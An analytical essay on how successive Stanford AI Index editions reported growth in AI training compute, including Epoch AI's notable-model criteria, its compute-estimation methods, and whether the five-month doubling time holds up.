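The 2023 edition of the Index moved training compute from the technical chapter, where the 2019 edition had put it, to the chapter on research and development, but kept MLPerf in the technical chapter. Without giving a growth rate, the editors wrote that the compute used by "significant" machine learning systems, as they then called Epoch AI's notable models, had grown exponentially, and that language models increasingly needed the most compute.

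The 2024 edition gave no rate either, but it listed training compute for three models: AlexNet at 470 petaFLOP, the original Transformer at 7,400 petaFLOP, and Google's Gemini Ultra at 50 billion petaFLOP. The AlexNet and Gemini Ultra figures work out to a doubling time of 5.0 months. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) was the first of these editions to state a rate, putting the doubling time for notable models at about five months.

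### Which models count as notable

Epoch AI's database grew out of the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues built for their 2022 paper. Its January 2025 snapshot held 2,361 models, and Epoch AI counted more than 3,700 by November 2026. Only some of these are notable, and the 2025 edition of the Index put the number of notable models at 900.

Epoch AI's criteria for notable models have changed. In May 2024, a paper needed more than 1,000 citations to count as highly cited, and a model could also qualify if many people used a product based on it. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a documentation page from June 2026, raises the citation threshold to 5,000, though the main database page still gives 1,000. It also includes any model whose training cost exceeds both $1 million and 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far. Epoch AI's staff can add other models at their discretion.

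Expensive models usually used a lot of compute, so the cost rule now lets a model qualify as notable partly because of its compute, the quantity that the trend line measures. The cost threshold rises with the record. Cheaper models can qualify only on other grounds.

The number of notable models in a given year also depends on when someone counts them. The 2025 edition used a snapshot from 17 March 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used one from 12 February 2026.

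| Year of release | Notable models, 2025 edition | Notable models, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |

The lower count for 2018 suggests that Epoch AI removed some older models from the notable list. The increase for 2024 probably comes mostly from late additions. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. In the 2025 edition, the editors suggested that larger training runs and more complex technology might explain why the number of notable models had fallen by 42% in 2024. In the later snapshot, the fall is only 18%.

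Late additions could also affect the growth rate. If less prominent models tend to use less compute, a snapshot taken before they are added will overstate the typical compute of the latest year's models and make the fitted line too steep at the end. Epoch AI has not published an estimate of this effect.

### Estimating undisclosed compute

Epoch AI records a model's training compute when the developer publishes it and estimates it otherwise. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three estimation methods, two of which are essentially those OpenAI used in 2018.

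Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can. For the original Transformer, it adds up the arithmetic in each layer and gets about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP for one token in the forward pass. Training used batches of 25,000 tokens and ran for 300,000 steps, and the backward pass again triples the total:

3.1 × 10^8 × 3 × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP

The database lists 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which equals the Index's 7,400 petaFLOP, and OpenAI's estimate of 0.089 petaflop/s-days converts to 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token, so Epoch AI counts only the active part.

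The hardware method needs more assumptions. OpenAI reported that it trained ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. It did not report which number format the chips used, and this affects their speed. Epoch AI assumes a 16-bit format, which gives a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and 30% utilisation:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

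The third method estimates training compute from benchmark scores, for models whose developers disclose very little. Epoch AI takes models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fits a curve of score against compute. It then uses the curve to find the compute that probably produced the other model's score. Combining several benchmarks improves the estimate, as does any information about the developer's hardware. The method can overestimate compute if a developer has found a more efficient way to train, because the model will score as well as others that used more compute. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

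Each entry has a confidence label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" entries should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI gives the GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one, because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

### The 2025 edition

The five-month doubling time appears in both the highlights and the research chapter of the 2025 edition. Stanford HAI credited the figure to Epoch AI in the chapter, but only to "new research" in the highlights. The highlights specified "notable AI models", whereas the 2019 bullet had referred to "compute".

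Neither passage gives the years the rate covers. The chart beside the longer passage begins in 2003, but Epoch AI's published growth rates for notable models begin in 2010. Training compute grew much more slowly before then, so applying the five-month figure to the whole chart would overestimate growth from 2003 to 2010.

The 2025 edition uses the same examples as the 2024 edition, except that it replaces Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it lists at 38 billion petaFLOP. AlexNet is still listed at 470 petaFLOP, the value OpenAI calculated in 2018. One footnote wrongly defines a petaFLOP as 10^15 operations *per second*, although these figures are totals, not speeds. A footnote on the previous page correctly defines a FLOP as a single operation.

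Stanford HAI also reported that the training compute of the ten largest Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold a year elsewhere since 2018. Epoch AI's more precise figures are 2.9 and 4.8, or doubling times of 7.8 and 5.3 months. Epoch AI used its full database rather than only the notable models because it found that Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable.

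The size of the gap depends on how Epoch AI fits the lines. It chooses between a single straight line and one with a break, and favours the simpler version when both fit about equally well. Always using the best-scoring version gives growth of 3.5 times a year for China and 4.3 times for everyone else. China's growth is slower under both methods, but the gap is less than half as large when the best-scoring version is always used.

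### Five months or six

Training compute doubled every 5.3 months on average from AlexNet to GPT-4o, but this is only weak support for the Index's five-month figure. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores and called such estimates more speculative than most of its others. The doubling time would be 4.5 months if the true value were 31 times higher, and 6.5 months if it were 31 times lower.

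The edition's third example shows how much the doubling time depends on which models are compared. Training compute doubled every 14 months between AlexNet and the Transformer, then every 3.7 months between the Transformer and GPT-4o. The Transformer was important but small, so it falls far below a line between the other two. AlexNet and GPT-4o were both large for their time, so that line describes growth among the largest models better than growth among notable models in general.

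A fit to the whole sample is more reliable. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported that the compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and described this as doubling "roughly every six months". That growth rate gives a doubling time of 5.6 months. The rounded figure changes from five months to six when the growth factor falls below about 4.5 a year, so a revision from 4.6 to 4.4 would be enough to change it.

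Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from rounding. But a doubling time of exactly five months means growth of 5.3 times a year, which is above the 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6 that Epoch AI gave for notable models in May 2024. After five years, compute growing at the Index's rate would be about 2.5 times larger than compute growing at 4.4 times a year. "Between five and six months" would have been more accurate than either round number.

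### Whether growth was faster in the last five years

Directly after the five-month figure, the 2025 AI Index says that "this trend has been especially pronounced in the last five years". Growth with a constant doubling time cannot be more pronounced in one period than in another, because it multiplies compute by the same factor in every five-year period and is a straight line on a logarithmic chart like the one in the Index.

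The wording is probably left over from the 2024 edition, where the same sentence followed a general remark that compute had increased exponentially. In 2025 the editors inserted Epoch AI's doubling time between the two sentences, so "this trend" now seems to refer to the five-month doubling.

Most of the absolute increase was recent. With a five-month doubling time, compute doubles 12 times in five years, so more than 99.9% of the total comes from the latest five years. But the same would be true at the end of any other five-year period with that doubling time.

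The sentence could also mean that the growth rate itself had risen. Epoch AI's fits from May 2024 allow a comparison:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 times | 2.7 to 3.8 | 7.2 months |
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Notable | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 times | 1.5 to 11.8 | 5.6 months |
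| Ten largest | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 times | 5.9 to 8.0 | 4.3 months |
| Ten largest | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |

For notable models, growth looks faster in recent years. Epoch AI tested this by fitting a line with a bend in it. The best fit put the bend in December 2018, after which compute grew about 5.6 times a year, doubling every 4.9 months. This is close to the Index's five-month doubling. But when Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the bent line beat the straight one only 42% of the time, and the date of the bend could be anywhere from 2013 to 2023. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration, but its analysis did not establish one.

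The largest models show the opposite pattern, with growth slowing around 2018. Language models may help explain the difference. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because they started far below the largest models in other fields. Around mid-2020, roughly when GPT-3 came out, the leading language models caught up with the overall frontier and their growth slowed to about fivefold a year. A sample of notable models includes many of these fast-growing language models, so its average growth can accelerate even while growth among the largest models slows.

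In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training compute in both groups had recently grown by a factor of four to five a year. It estimated similar rates for the top models of individual companies, about fivefold a year for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold for Meta, though the uncertainty intervals were wide.

### Newer estimates

Epoch AI's page on the trend since 2010 still gives a growth rate of 4.4 times a year for notable models. Its revised estimates put AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master below Google's 2016 translation system in training compute, so they are no longer high outliers. The 4.2-fold rate that excludes them is therefore the better guide for the largest models.

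The latest figure for the largest models covers only language models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that their training compute had grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is a factor of four to six a year, or a doubling time of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The Index's "about five months" therefore fits the largest language models well, and somewhat better than it fits the notable models it was describing.

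These numbers are not strictly comparable with the older ones because Epoch AI changed its definition of a frontier model. In July 2026 it defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when they were released, but by November it used the five largest. A smaller group stays closer in size to the largest model so far but leaves fewer models for fitting a trend.

Record-setting training runs give a slightly slower rate. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold, doubling every 5.8 months. Starting from GPT-3 lowers the measured rate because it was well ahead of other language models in 2020. A year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI knew of no larger run, although growth of five times a year would have produced one of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have paused, or a developer may have trained a larger model without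 publishing enough for an estimate. A line fitted to all the data since 2020 would be slow to reflect a one-year pause.

### The 2026 edition

The 2026 edition doesn't repeat the five-month figure in its pages on training compute, reporting only "clear growth" and an increase of several orders of magnitude. The editors put more emphasis on how little developers now disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the editors thought these figures probably understated the real growth.

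They also pointed out that outsiders can estimate compute even when a developer doesn't report it, but Epoch AI's two better methods need the missing details. Epoch AI can't count operations without a parameter count and dataset size, and it has to guess at the hardware total without a training time. It then has to rely more on benchmark scores and second-hand reports, so its estimates for the newest and largest models are likely to be the least certain. The editors drew a similar conclusion, writing that the recent comparison between China and the United States "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers had not reported their compute.

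In this edition, the chapter's highlights and its section on hardware report that installed compute capacity had grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Readers could mistake this rate for an update to the five-month figure, because the chapter's overview describes it as growth in "the computing power behind these models" right after a sentence about notable models. If the rate did describe training compute, the doubling time would have lengthened to seven months.

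Most of that capacity is not used to train any particular model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's share in 2024 went to experiments. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% utilisation, 17.1 million of them could in principle do all the arithmetic needed to train Grok 4 in less than a day.
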